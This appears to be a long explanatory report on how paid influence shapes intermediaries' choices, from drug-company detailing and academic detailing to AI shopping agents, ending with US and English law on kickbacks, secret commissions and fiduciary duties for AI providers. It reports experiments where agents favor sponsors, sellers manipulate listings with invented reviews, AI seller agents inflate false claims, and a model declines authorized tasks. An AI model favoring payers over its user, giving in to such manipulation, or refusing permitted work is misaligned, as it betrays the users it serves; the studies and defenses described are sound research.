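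Before the policies, the average promoted drug had a 19.3% share of prescriptions in its class. That share then fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), a relative decline of 8.7%. Unpromoted drugs gained an average of 0.84 points. The fall in promoted drugs' share was statistically significant in all of the eight classes except diabetes drugs and antipsychotics.

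An effect of this size is believable. Agha and Zeltzer estimate that abolishing every payment would have cut prescriptions of new blood thinners by about 19%, and these centers abolished only some payments.

In *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps’ Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* (Rea, 2017), Larkin acknowledges that the study can't definitively prove causation. A center that tightens its gift rules may also be changing its teaching or its list of preferred drugs. But the policies began at different times over six years, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain the result. The study also measured only prescribing. Michael Schoenbaum, a co-author, said in a statement carried by NNLM, a network of medical libraries, that the effects on costs and patients' health still needed study.

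### Rules with penalties

None of the 19 centers banned sales visits completely. The most common rule was a ban on meals and other small gifts. Representatives could still come and talk, so Larkin thinks this is a sign that the gifts themselves influence doctors.

Eleven centers restricted gifts, limited where representatives could go, and had a way to enforce both rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of these, but at only one of the eight centers that lacked one or more of these measures. According to ENTtoday, the strictest policies barred representatives from patient-care areas, required them to register and take training, and penalized both representatives and doctors for violations. This comparison is less certain than the main result. With about 110 doctors per center, the study could easily have missed a real change at some centers, and those willing to punish their own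 doctors probably differ from the others in ways besides their rules.

Enforcement plausibly matters because many people don't know the rules. Fewer than half of the clinical investigators interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their own institution's policies, according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*.

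A later study of opioids (Eisenberg and colleagues, 2020, summarized by Gharbia and colleagues) also found the largest effect where centers combined their rules. It examined restrictions on gifts, speaking fees and sales visits, along with disclosure requirements. Disclosure requirements alone were associated with 2.5% fewer days of opioids supplied per prescriber. A ban on representatives was associated with 4.7% fewer, though that estimate was less certain. All four rules together were associated with a reduction of 8.8%, or about 116 days' supply a year for an average prescriber.

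### Gift bans, medical training and the industry's code

Vermont banned most gifts to doctors, including meals, in 2009. Massachusetts also limited meals, but relaxed those limits in 2012. Both states had disclosure rules as well, so the effect of the restrictions alone is hard to measure. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found that doctors adopted new drugs more slowly in places and organizations that restricted marketing. One of the stronger studies it covered suggested that gift restrictions slowed adoption more than disclosure did. Another found that doctors whose medical schools had limited contact with the industry were less likely to use new drugs later, so these limits may affect doctors' habits long after graduation.

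Slower adoption of a new drug can be good or bad for patients. It saves money when the drug is an expensive version of an old one. But when the drug prevents more strokes than the old one, a patient may have a stroke because the doctor hadn't heard of the new drug. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by studying market share.

The US drug industry tightened its voluntary code in 2009, prohibiting many non-educational gifts but still allowing modest meals with a sales talk. *Changes in Japanese physicians’ relationships with the pharmaceutical industry* notes that promotion declined afterward. The code doesn't account for all of the decline, because hospitals were also adopting their own restrictions and Congress passed the Sunshine Act in 2010.

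In Israel, self-regulation changed how drug companies paid doctors. *Regulating the relationship between physicians and pharmaceutical companies* reports that companies moved from lavish hospitality to contracts. One executive said the old conferences had half a day of science on Thursday, a two-hour meeting on Friday and nothing scheduled over the weekend. That executive's company stopped supporting weekend conferences unless doctors paid for the weekend themselves. Another company still allowed work-related gifts costing under $10. Contracts are easier to inspect than hospitality, but they can also make a payment look legitimate.

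Sellers have also added digital channels. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* finds that companies combine them with visits and that the personal relationship remains the main influence on doctors. Companies would probably have moved online anyway, so this is weak evidence that restrictions pushed them there.

Rules about what representatives say have a poorer record than rules about gifts. In 2004, France introduced a charter that required representatives to give doctors approved product information, but Brax and colleagues cite an official report that found the charter ineffective and hard to supervise. After the scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that damaged patients' heart valves, French government inspectors concluded that there was "no alternative to banning pharmaceutical detailing", in a translation by the French drug bulletin Prescrire.

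### Academic detailing

Doctors who stop seeing representatives still need to learn about new drugs. In academic detailing, a pharmacist or another trained educator with no ties to a drug company visits doctors one at a time to explain the evidence. According to *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, the inventors of academic detailing copied the method from sales representatives. The educator asks what the doctor knows and does now, then fits the message to the answer. As one reason doctors need this help, the review notes that organizations published 188 new clinical guidelines in 2022 alone.

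Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai tested the idea in a 1983 randomized trial of 435 doctors who overused certain drugs, including propoxyphene and the vasodilators for dementia that Avorn had asked Boston doctors about. Some doctors got printed material and visits from clinical pharmacists, some got only the printed material, and the rest got neither. Doctors who got visits cut their prescribing of these drugs by 14% compared with those who got nothing, while printed material alone made no significant difference. *Strategies To Increase Alcohol Screening in Health Care Settings* adds that prescribing changed more when the pharmacist came back more often.

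The result for propoxyphene contrasts with an earlier effort by its manufacturer's representatives, who failed to reduce its use when a regulator made them warn doctors about it. Representatives may be bad at discouraging sales, although the two efforts differed in other ways.

Later trials found smaller effects. A 2007 review for Cochrane, an organization that evaluates medical evidence, covered 69 randomized trials of outreach visits. In those that measured prescribing, the median improvement was 4.8 percentage points. Outreach is also harder to fund than sales visits. A drug company recovers the cost of a visit from extra prescriptions, while the savings from good advice go mostly to insurers and patients rather than to the organization that sent the educator.

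### Asking the agent for a table

Nobody can take an AI agent to lunch, so protecting it means limiting what sellers and providers put in its context, or outweighing it. The cheapest defense needs only the user. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated Wu and colleagues' test of sponsored flights on ten open models and two from OpenAI. It added one of four short sentences to the user's request:

| Added to the request | Chose the sponsor, ten open models | Chose the sponsor, two OpenAI models |
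|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

When the user added the last sentence, one small IBM model still chose the sponsor in 8% of trials, and the other eleven models did so in 1% or fewer. A system prompt from the provider instructing GPT-4o to serve only the customer lowered its rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's sentence lowered it to zero.

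The table may have contributed little to the result. The best-performing sentence also includes an instruction to buy the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked nearly as well alone. That instruction suits a choice between two similar flights, but it would produce the wrong ticket for a traveler who would gladly pay $40 more to avoid a night in an airport.

Nobody has tested the sentence asking for a table on harmful products. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the payday-loan experiment without that sentence, and the ten open models promoted the lenders in 95.8% of trials, while the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The paper argues that a table wouldn't help there, because a person in financial distress can't shop around. A neutral table of payday lenders would also leave out the option of not borrowing, just as a table of flights would leave out any flight that a paid search tool omitted.

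### Removing sellers' prose

Users shouldn't have to know a special sentence, and shops and tool directories can change what every agent reads. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested this with listings for tools that AI agents use, such as email senders. In one task the agent had to email 120 people, and it could choose a tool that handled three recipients or one that handled 500. Wang added praise with no information in it, such as "world-class", to the listing of the tool that couldn't do the job. The table shows how often OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool, across four kinds of task with a numeric limit:

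| How the listing was written | Weaker tool praised | No praise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 49% | 84% |
| Separate data fields | 75% | 88% |

Data fields helped this model mainly by weakening the effect of praise, since without praise it did almost as well with prose as with data fields. Data fields alone didn't help the slightly larger GPT-5.4-mini, but it chose the capable tool every time when the sales text was also removed. Praise did the most damage when the tools were harder to compare, such as when one limit was in megabytes and the other in gigabytes. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that didn't cover the required country or language.

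Warnings to the agent were less reliable. In an earlier experiment, Wang told models in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners, and this changed the choices of one model in five.

Wang also explains why sellers won't voluntarily stop praising their products. Suppose two equally good tools each get half the business. In the test with nano, praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 23, so if only one seller added it, that tool's share would rise to 23/24, or 96%. If the rival adds praise too, each goes back to half, and both have paid for the writing. If the directory removes praise before the agent reads the listing, neither seller has a reason to write any.

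Data fields hold only what the directory's designers thought to ask, and few shops have a field for whether headphones hurt after an hour. Sellers can also lie in a field as easily as in a sentence. Wang recommends that directories verify the fields, but hasn't tested this.

### When sellers use AI too

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Toolflation* that sellers' text can also help the buyer. Ten real data-collection tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products, and another ten to answer questions about Instagram accounts. The researchers ran every tool on every question beforehand, so they knew which tools could answer each question. Each tool had an AI seller agent that rewrote its description over 19 rounds, with the sole instruction to get the tool selected more often. The AI agents that chose among the tools could read nothing else about them.

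Sellers running on all five models claimed more and more. With four of the models, buyers still chose capable tools, and in 11 of 16 markets they answered more questions than they had with the original descriptions, because the longer descriptions helped them identify the good tools. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of what the sellers claimed was missing from the sample output they had been shown, and the sellers copied one another until their descriptions were nearly the same. Buyers' success on the Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would have got by picking at random.

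Deleting all seller text would have prevented the collapse, but it would also have removed the detail that helped in the other markets. Tang and colleagues suggest that the platform, which can observe its tools running, show what each tool outputs beside its description. This idea, still only a proposal, would give agents something like academic detailing, an independent account of the product. An online shop could similarly show each product's return rate.

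### Filtering out manipulation

A filter is meant to remove manipulative listings and leave the rest alone. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, had a language model score each listing for five kinds of persuasion, including stacked endorsements, attacks on named rivals and stories that guide the reader to a verdict. They also used two simpler checks for unnatural text and stuffed keywords. The system moved any flagged listing to the bottom of the ranking and recorded the reason so that the seller could appeal. In one attack, an engine hose rose from tenth place to first after its seller added an invented account of trying several hoses and finding the rivals worse.

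The filter caught 90% of attacks written as a chain of reasoning and 96% of those written as reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. Rewriting or shortening every listing stopped a similar share of attacks but pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest listings out of the top three, while the filter pushed out 0.6%.

A filter that wrongly flags only 1.2% of honest listings can still harm many sellers if manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 listings are manipulated. The filter would catch about 93 of them and flag about 119 honest ones, so more than half of the listings it demoted would be honest.

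The filter also misses subtler methods. It caught only 50% of the reasoning attacks on ordinary web pages, and it failed on listings that exaggerated their relevance without giving arguments for choosing them. Its instructions treat a single certification or a plain rating as normal, so a short cue such as "recommended by audio experts" would probably pass, even though that phrase let a seller charge GPT-4o almost 20% more. The filter also doesn't check whether any claim is true.

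### Shuffling the options

Shuffling the list gives each seller a turn in the position the model favors, so no seller can buy a permanent advantage at the top. In Wang's tests, OpenAI's two small models chose the first of two identical tools about 72 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second.

Changing the order of the list doesn't improve any single choice. In the Gemini markets that Tang and colleagues studied, buyers took the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of questions. Because the order changed for every question, no seller benefited for long, but the buyers were choosing almost at random.

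The position of bad options can also affect a model's choice. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that reshuffling the options changed 17.8% of one small model's answers and 11.0% of another's. Moving only the options that the model had already ruled out changed 15.3% and 6.0%. The paper's method therefore removes those options before the final comparison. An agent could also choose several times, with the options in a different order each time, and use the most common answer, but five runs would take about five times as much computing.

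Shops have a commercial reason to resist shuffling, since they sell the top positions. Shuffling can also hurt buyers when a shop ranks its products honestly, because it removes the information about which products are most relevant.

### Testing each new model

A provider can change its model without telling sellers or users how its choices will differ. Besbes and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top row. Advice based on an audit of the preview would have been wrong for the official release.

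Besbes and colleagues propose public dashboards that show how each model release responds to position, price, ratings and badges. Buecheler and colleagues have published their price-equivalent test so that others can rerun it on new models, and testing one cue takes 1,152 short trials. These tests are inexpensive to run, but a test of the model alone misses whatever the provider has added to the system prompt. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing a commercial chatbot is hard without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. Sellers can also read a public dashboard, and if it reveals which sentence works best on a new model, they won't need to run the tests themselves. No shopping agent appears to have a public audit after every update.

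### Keeping buying and selling agents apart

A shop's own sales agent resembles a drug representative more than a product listing does, because it can answer objections. Tannenbaum (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* that buyers should have an adviser free to recommend buying nothing, and that merchants should have a separate, openly commercial agent. Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to such a sales agent, so it would benefit from this arrangement.

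The paper's supporting test used only five invented shopping cases. GPT-5-nano proposed a next step toward a purchase in all five when instructed to sell and in two when instructed to assist. It clearly picked the right product in three of the five under either instruction. In one case, the buyer might outgrow an office after six months, but the model recommended a 24-month contract when instructed to sell. A model that serves both sides could make the same mistake for a user who thought its advice was neutral.

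Separate agents can still influence each other when they talk. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an agent instructed to persuade another got the slot it wanted in 36.3% of runs, compared with 2.7% without that instruction. Another 34.9% ended without a deal, often because the persuader rejected a compromise. A buying agent might be safer if it sent written questions and accepted only short factual answers, much as some hospitals keep representatives out of patient-care areas. But it then couldn't negotiate a discount or learn about a problem it hadn't thought to ask about. Nobody appears to have tested this restriction on a shopping agent.

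## Liability for paying an intermediary

In the United States, paying someone to recommend a product can be a serious crime if a federal health program pays for the product. For most other purchases, the payment is wrongful mainly when the intermediary owes the buyer a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest. No court appears to have decided whether AI providers owe their users this duty. A bill before the US Senate would impose similar duties on AI providers, but its published draft doesn't mention commissions from sellers.

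Suppose a retailer pays an AI provider 5% of every sale that its agent completes. A user asks for headphones, and the agent buys a $140 pair from that retailer, which earns the provider $7. Another shop sells the same pair for $130 and pays no commission. The only warning is a line in the provider's terms of service, which mentions that merchants may compensate it. Three bodies of law could apply to a payment like this:

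| | US Anti-Kickback Statute | US agency law | English tort of bribery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Payer and recipient | The disloyal agent, and a payer who knowingly helps | Payer and recipient |
| State of mind | Knowing and willful, with a purpose of inducing business | None required of the agent | No corrupt motive required |
| Remedy | Prison, fines, exclusion from federal programs | The agent gives up the payment and may lose its fee | The amount of the payment, without proof of loss |
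| Does disclosure excuse it? | No | Only with informed consent | Only with fully informed consent |

### Kickbacks in federal health programs

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to knowingly and willfully offer, pay, request or accept "remuneration" in return for referring a patient, or for ordering or recommending something that a federal health program such as Medicare or Medicaid covers. Remuneration means anything of value, including a lunch. Each violation carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000.

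Companies that pay doctors for prescriptions usually present the payment as a fee for a talk or advice, and the doctor may do real work for the money. In *United States v. Greber* (1985), a federal appeals court held that a payment is illegal if even one of its purposes is to induce referrals, even if it also pays for real work. Alvin Greber, a physician, ran a company that supplied portable heart monitors and billed Medicare for them. The company passed 40% of each Medicare payment, up to $65 per patient, to the doctor who had ordered the monitor, and called this a fee for interpreting the results. But it paid some doctors even when Greber had interpreted the results himself, and he had testified in an earlier case that doctors wouldn't use the service without the fee.

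Taken literally, this "one purpose" test could make a hospital's ordinary contracts with its doctors illegal. Regulators have therefore defined safe harbors, which are arrangements the government won't prosecute. A consulting contract can qualify, for example, if it sets a fair market price in advance and the price doesn't depend on referrals. A payment outside the safe harbors may still be legal, depending on intent. Telling the patient about a payment doesn't place it in a safe harbor, nor does reporting it under the Sunshine Act.

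Most large cases also use the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss from false bills, plus a penalty for each bill. Since 2010, a bill for anything "resulting from" a kickback has counted as false. The minimum penalty was $14,308 per bill in 2025, so a $300 prescription could cost the company more than $15,000. A whistleblower who starts a successful case gets a share of the money.

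In 2020 Novartis agreed to pay $678 million in the largest settlement over speaker programs. The company had paid doctors to speak at tens of thousands of events between 2002 and 2011, mainly to promote heart and diabetes drugs. According to the Justice Department, many of these events were social dinners at expensive restaurants with little or no discussion of the drugs, and some never took place. A former sales representative brought the case. In April 2025 Gilead agreed to pay $202 million over similar dinners held between 2011 and 2017 to promote its HIV drugs.

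The words "resulting from" raise the same problem of causation that researchers face. By early 2025, three federal appeals courts required the government to show that the doctor would not have written the prescription without the kickback, while a fourth required only a link between the kickback and the prescription. An investigator with access to an AI agent could test causation directly by rerunning the purchase without the commission.

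The statute doesn't apply to headphones, but it could apply if the agent ordered glucose sensors for a Medicare patient from a supplier that paid the 5% fee. The statute covers anyone who arranges or recommends a purchase, not only doctors, and a fee that rises with sales doesn't fit the usual safe harbor for service contracts. Claiming that the fee paid for checkout software would not be a defense under *Greber* if another purpose was to get the agent to choose the supplier's sensors.

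The supplier has a better argument under *United States v. Sorensen*, a 2025 appeals court ruling. Sorensen's company sold orthopedic braces and paid marketing firms that found interested patients and sent draft prescriptions to their doctors. The court overturned his conviction because the firms were advertisers with no power over the doctors' decisions, and the doctors had rejected most of the drafts. An AI agent that only showed the patient an advertisement would resemble those firms, but one that chose the supplier and placed the order would have the influence they lacked.

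### Who the agent is in law

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, sets out the agent's duty of loyalty in sections 8.01 to 8.06. Section 8.01 requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Section 8.02 bars the agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business. Sections 8.03 to 8.05 restrict acting for the other side, competing with the principal, and using the principal's property or confidential information.

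These duties are strict. A human buyer who secretly took $7 from the shop would breach section 8.02 even if the headphones were the best value on the market. The principal could claim the $7, and perhaps the buyer's own fee, without showing that the money had affected the choice. The principal could also sue the shop if it knew that it was helping the buyer break this duty.

Under section 8.06, the principal can consent to the payment. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must cover a specific transaction or a type of transaction that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

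An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, because the Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, but the company behind it might be. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), says courts are unlikely to impose the duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, because agency requires the principal to exercise direct control. This is debatable. Lawyers are their clients' agents even though clients don't control how they do research, and a user can tell a shopping agent what to buy, limit its spending and call it off. Consent may be the bigger obstacle, because a company becomes an agent only if it agrees to act for the principal, and its terms of service can deny that it has. Such a denial wouldn't settle the question, because courts also look at conduct.

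If the provider isn't the user's agent, agency law treats its 5% much like a review website's affiliate commission.

### Secret commissions and the car finance ruling

A secret commission is a payment from a seller to an intermediary that the principal doesn't know about. The leading English case is now the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025). It concerned three people who had bought cars on credit from dealers who arranged the loans and took commissions from the lenders. The customers had been told either nothing about a commission or only that the lender might pay one. The Court of Appeal had ruled for the customers in 2024, exposing lenders to claims over millions of similar loans.

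The Supreme Court rejected the claims based on bribery and fiduciary duty. It held that a lender is liable for bribery only if it pays someone who owes the customer a fiduciary duty of loyalty. A person takes on this duty by undertaking, in words or by conduct, to act only in someone else's interests. A customer's trust in a dealer, or dependence on one, doesn't create the duty. The dealers had given no such undertaking. They were selling cars for their own profit and arranged loans as part of the sale. The court also overruled a 2021 decision that had allowed bribery claims based on a weaker duty to give disinterested advice.

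The rules are much stricter when the intermediary is a fiduciary. The payment is lawful only if the principal gave fully informed consent, which requires disclosure of all the material facts. Otherwise the principal automatically recovers the amount of the bribe without proving any loss. The court kept this remedy because it deters bribery. A separate claim against the payer for assisting a breach of fiduciary duty requires proof that the payer was dishonest (Three Stone, *All change secret commissions*, 2025).

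One borrower, Johnson, still won under the Consumer Credit Act, which lets courts change a loan when the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. His dealer had received a commission of £1,650.95, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Supreme Court Clarifies Secret Commission Claims and Unfair Relationships in Car Finance*. The law firm Mills & Reeve puts this at 26% of the amount borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit. Nobody had told Johnson about the commission or about a commercial tie between the dealer and the lender. The lender had also broken the regulator's rules. The Supreme Court ordered the lender to pay Johnson a sum equal to the commission.

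Failing to disclose a commission doesn't by itself make a loan unfair. A court also considers the type of commission, its size relative to the cost of the credit, the borrower's characteristics and compliance with the regulator's rules. This law covers credit agreements, so a headphone buyer who paid in cash couldn't use it. If the AI agent also arranged an installment loan and took a commission from the lender, the buyer might have a claim.

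The AI provider differs from the car dealers in ways that could matter to an English court. A dealer owns the car and obviously wants to sell it, while the provider sells no headphones and presents its software as shopping for the user. A&O Shearman's *No bribery or breach of fiduciary duty* explains that the duty may arise when someone exercises judgment on another person's behalf, depending partly on whether they agreed to put their own interests aside. An agent that picks the shop and spends the user's money fits the description of exercising judgment for someone else better than a dealer does. Whether the provider has agreed to put its own interests aside depends on its advertising and its terms.

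### The delayed compensation for car buyers

After the ruling, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) designed a compensation scheme based on unfair relationships, so that borrowers like Johnson wouldn't have to sue one by one. Payments were due to start in 2026. Three lenders and a consumer group challenged the scheme, and a tribunal suspended parts of it on July 2, 2026. The hearing will run from February 16 to March 3, 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). Until the case ends, lenders must gather data on commissions but don't have to calculate or pay compensation. If the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027.

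The FCA estimates the total at £7.5 billion. *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027* (Ingham, 2026) gives an average of £829 across 12.1 million agreements, which would come to about £10 billion. The lower total presumably allows for borrowers who never claim. The calculations are also in dispute. The tribunal delayed the hearing partly to make the FCA explain them, according to Law360's *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty*. In late November, *£10 error could delay car finance scandal compensation for millions of drivers* (Jervis, 2026) described an error in an interest rate figure that could leave some borrowers underpaid. Lenders may make early offers that match the scheme, but a customer who accepts one gives up any further claim (Wraight, 2026, *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final*).

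### Commission bans in finance

Regulators can also ban a commission in advance, so that nobody has to prove disloyalty afterward. In January 2021 the FCA banned car finance commissions that rose with the interest rate the dealer set, but left other commissions legal. It had found that the banned kind could cost a customer about £1,100 in extra interest on a typical four-year loan of £10,000.

Britain went further with investment advice. From the end of 2012, advisers could no longer take commissions from the companies whose investments they recommended, and had to charge clients directly. The Netherlands and Australia brought in similar bans in 2013. Reviews for the FCA found that in Britain, sales fell for products that had paid high commissions, which suggests that commissions had been steering advice. But the share of investment products sold without advice rose from about 40% to about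 two thirds within a few years, although some of those sales probably moved online for other reasons. More advisers also turned away clients with little to invest.

A similar ban on AI providers would stop the 5%, but the first section showed that it would not stop the influence of wording. It could also end free shopping agents that rely on merchant fees. The loss should be smaller than in finance, because running a shopping agent costs far less than an hour with a human adviser.

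### Terms of service as consent

A vague line in the terms of service is poor evidence that the user consented to the 5%, because the user doesn't learn the rate, which shops pay it, or whether it affects the agent's choice. Another borrower in *Hopcraft*, Wrench, had signed loan agreements whose terms mentioned a possible commission, but he hadn't read them. The commissions were £180 and £409, according to Hailsham Chambers' *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Ltd*. Wrench lost because the dealer wasn't a fiduciary. If it had been, such a clause could not have excused the payments under the Supreme Court's rule.

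A clause too vague to excuse disloyalty can still help the provider show that it owed the customer no duty of loyalty. English courts read the contract carefully when they decide whether a company undertook to act only for its customer, and terms that mention merchant fees or deny any duty of loyalty are evidence that it did not. The provider would weaken this defense if it advertised an agent that "works only for you".

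To get good consent for a single purchase, an agent might tell the user, "This shop pays us $7 for this order. Another sells the same headphones for $130 and pays us nothing." Almost any user would choose the other shop, and an agent that stops to ask such questions saves the user less effort. Section 8.06 also permits consent to a type of transaction, so a provider could disclose the 5% rate and its effect on the rankings once, when the user signs up. This disclosure might satisfy a court, but the experiments on sponsorship labels suggest it would change few choices.

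### Who has to prove intent

In a criminal kickback case, prosecutors must prove that people at the retailer or the provider acted knowingly and willfully. They would look for intent in contracts, emails, system prompts and training records, because the law doesn't attribute intent to the model. A fee due only on completed sales is some evidence that the retailer wanted more of them.

The user doesn't have to prove a corrupt motive in an English bribery claim, a rule courts have followed since at least *Industries & General Mortgage Co v Lewis* (1949). It is enough that the payer knew the recipient was acting for someone else and didn't tell that person about the payment. In a claim over an unfair loan, the lender has to prove that the relationship was fair.

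Training on profitable sales could bias a model without anyone intending it. A law that requires intent might not cover that bias. A strict duty of loyalty would, but only if the provider owed that duty.

### The AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5051, would create such duties by statute. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and its only listed sponsor, introduced it on July 21, 2026, after releasing a draft in June. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and appears not to have advanced since. Shopping sites and other online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let users send agents of their choice, so Amazon could no longer shut out every outside agent. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the FTC. His office's summary of the bill, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), argues that software with access to a person's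 email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner".

Under the Senate draft, an agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records of its actions that the user can see. It may not use the user's data for advertising. The user cannot waive any of these duties, even by accepting terms of service, so a provider would lose both possible uses of its clause about merchant fees.

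The draft lets providers charge users a fee but has no rule on fees from sellers. In the headphone example, buying the $140 pair instead of the identical $130 pair benefits the provider at the user's expense, so it would probably break the draft's ban on such actions. If the retailer that pays the 5% also had the lowest price, the user would suffer no obvious detriment, and the secret payment might be lawful. Section 8.02 of the Restatement is stricter because it bars the undisclosed payment itself. The draft's ban also covers only actions that benefit "the custodial user agent", which it defines as software, and software doesn't earn commissions. A court would probably read the term to include the provider, but Congress could easily state this in the text.

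The retailer would face no penalty under these duties, which apply only to agents and their providers. The draft gives users no right to sue. The FTC would enforce the law, counting each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. A provider would be responsible for its agents' breaches if they formed a pattern. The duties also cover only agents authorized to deal with the large platforms, so an agent that bought solely from small shops would not be bound by them.

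Providers could get a certificate from an approved private body, and the FTC would then presume that they complied unless someone showed otherwise. The certifier could not get most of its revenue from any single provider or large platform. But it could still get all of its revenue from ten providers together, which would give it a reason to please the companies it judges.

Davis Wright Tremaine, a US law firm, points out that the bill as introduced doesn't settle when an agent's purchase legally binds the user. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss if an agent misreads "book a good hotel in New York" and reserves a far more expensive room than the user expected.

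### Arguments over treating providers as fiduciaries

The case for a fiduciary duty is that users depend on the provider much as patients depend on a doctor. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure can't fix the conflict of interest, because the user never sees the options the agent rejected. They would place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with health care and finance, and only for tasks the user has delegated. They add that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough, because each user loses little and may never notice. Few users would sue over $7, even if the provider had earned $7 million from a million purchases.

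Some evidence suggests that such duties change what intermediaries sell. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, a retirement product that often pays brokers high commissions. After the US government moved to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard in 2016, sales of annuities with high charges fell by about half. A court struck the rule down in 2018. Brokers faced a regulator and known penalties, so the result is better evidence about an enforced duty than about a general promise of loyalty.

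Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, responds to the common objection that a chatbot is a tool and that selling a tool creates no duty of loyalty. Erickson argues that companies design chatbots to act as advisers on almost any subject, and that the duty would fall on those companies. This argument is stronger for an agent that spends the user's money than for one that answers a question about headphones, since a newspaper's reviewer also gives advice and isn't the reader's fiduciary.

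Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a different objection in 2019, when scholars proposed similar duties for social media companies. They argued that directors already have to serve shareholders, and that a company that earns its money from advertising can't easily be loyal to its users as well. Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that firms in health care and finance manage both sets of duties. Those firms mostly charge the patient or client, or an insurer, for their services. An AI provider that relies on merchant fees might have to change its business model before it could manage both, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the Senate bill's duties to push providers toward subscriptions and flat fees.

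A loyal agent could also become so protective that it fails to make purchases its user wants. Erickson accepts that an agent might refuse legal requests, such as a question about the best vape, and wants it to warn users and respect their decision. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a test of legal loyalty on 47 scenarios, found that a model sometimes declined tasks it had been authorized to do, to avoid exceeding its authority. The test is too small to show how common this is.

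The hardest practical problem is checking whether an agent has been loyal. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that an honest mistake about what the user wanted can look like favoritism, and that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show why it acted. Goodman also doubts that the FTC is independent enough for its role, after a 2026 Supreme Court ruling let the president fire its commissioners. A regulator would need access to the provider's system to test loyalty by rerunning purchases without the commission. A ban on commissions would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could look for the 5% commission in the provider's accounts without judging any recommendations.

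## Liability for misleading an intermediary

A drug company that misleads a doctor can be liable to a patient who never heard the claim, because the company's duty is mainly to warn the doctor. The law on misleading AI agents is much less settled. The test in United States, European Union and British consumer law is whether a claim would mislead a person, and no court or regulator appears to have decided what happens when only software reads it. The European Commission proposed rules for shopping agents in November 2026, but they mainly bind the companies that supply the agents, not the sellers who write marketing for the agents to read.

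### The learned intermediary doctrine

A manufacturer normally has to warn the people who will use its product. For prescription drugs, nearly every US state instead applies the learned intermediary doctrine. The company meets its duty by adequately warning the doctor, who is then responsible for choosing the drug and advising the patient. If the company told the doctor about a risk of bleeding and the doctor never told the patient, the patient's claim is against the doctor, but the patient can sue the company if it played down the risk.

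The learned intermediary doctrine gets its name from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1966. A woman had taken Sterling's drug chloroquine for arthritis, and it damaged her eyesight. The court called the doctor a "learned intermediary" and reasoned that a doctor who knew about the side effect and its symptoms would have had an excellent chance of preventing the injury. Sterling lost because it hadn't done enough to warn doctors. Today, drug companies use the doctrine mostly as a defense.

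Courts give several reasons for letting a drug company warn the doctor instead of the patient. A doctor knows the patient's history and other medicines, and can weigh a technical warning that might only frighten the patient. The patient also can't get the drug without a prescription, so the company knows that a doctor will always be involved. These reasons depend on the doctor judging the drug independently, which is harder to believe when sales representatives supply much of the information and seldom mention serious side effects.

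### Cases that limit the doctrine

In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court made an exception for drugs that companies advertise to patients, holding that these companies can't rely only on having warned the doctor. Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive implanted in the arm, directly to women. But the court also said that courts should presume a company's advertising was adequate if it followed federal rules. Few other states have adopted the exception, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to in 2012.

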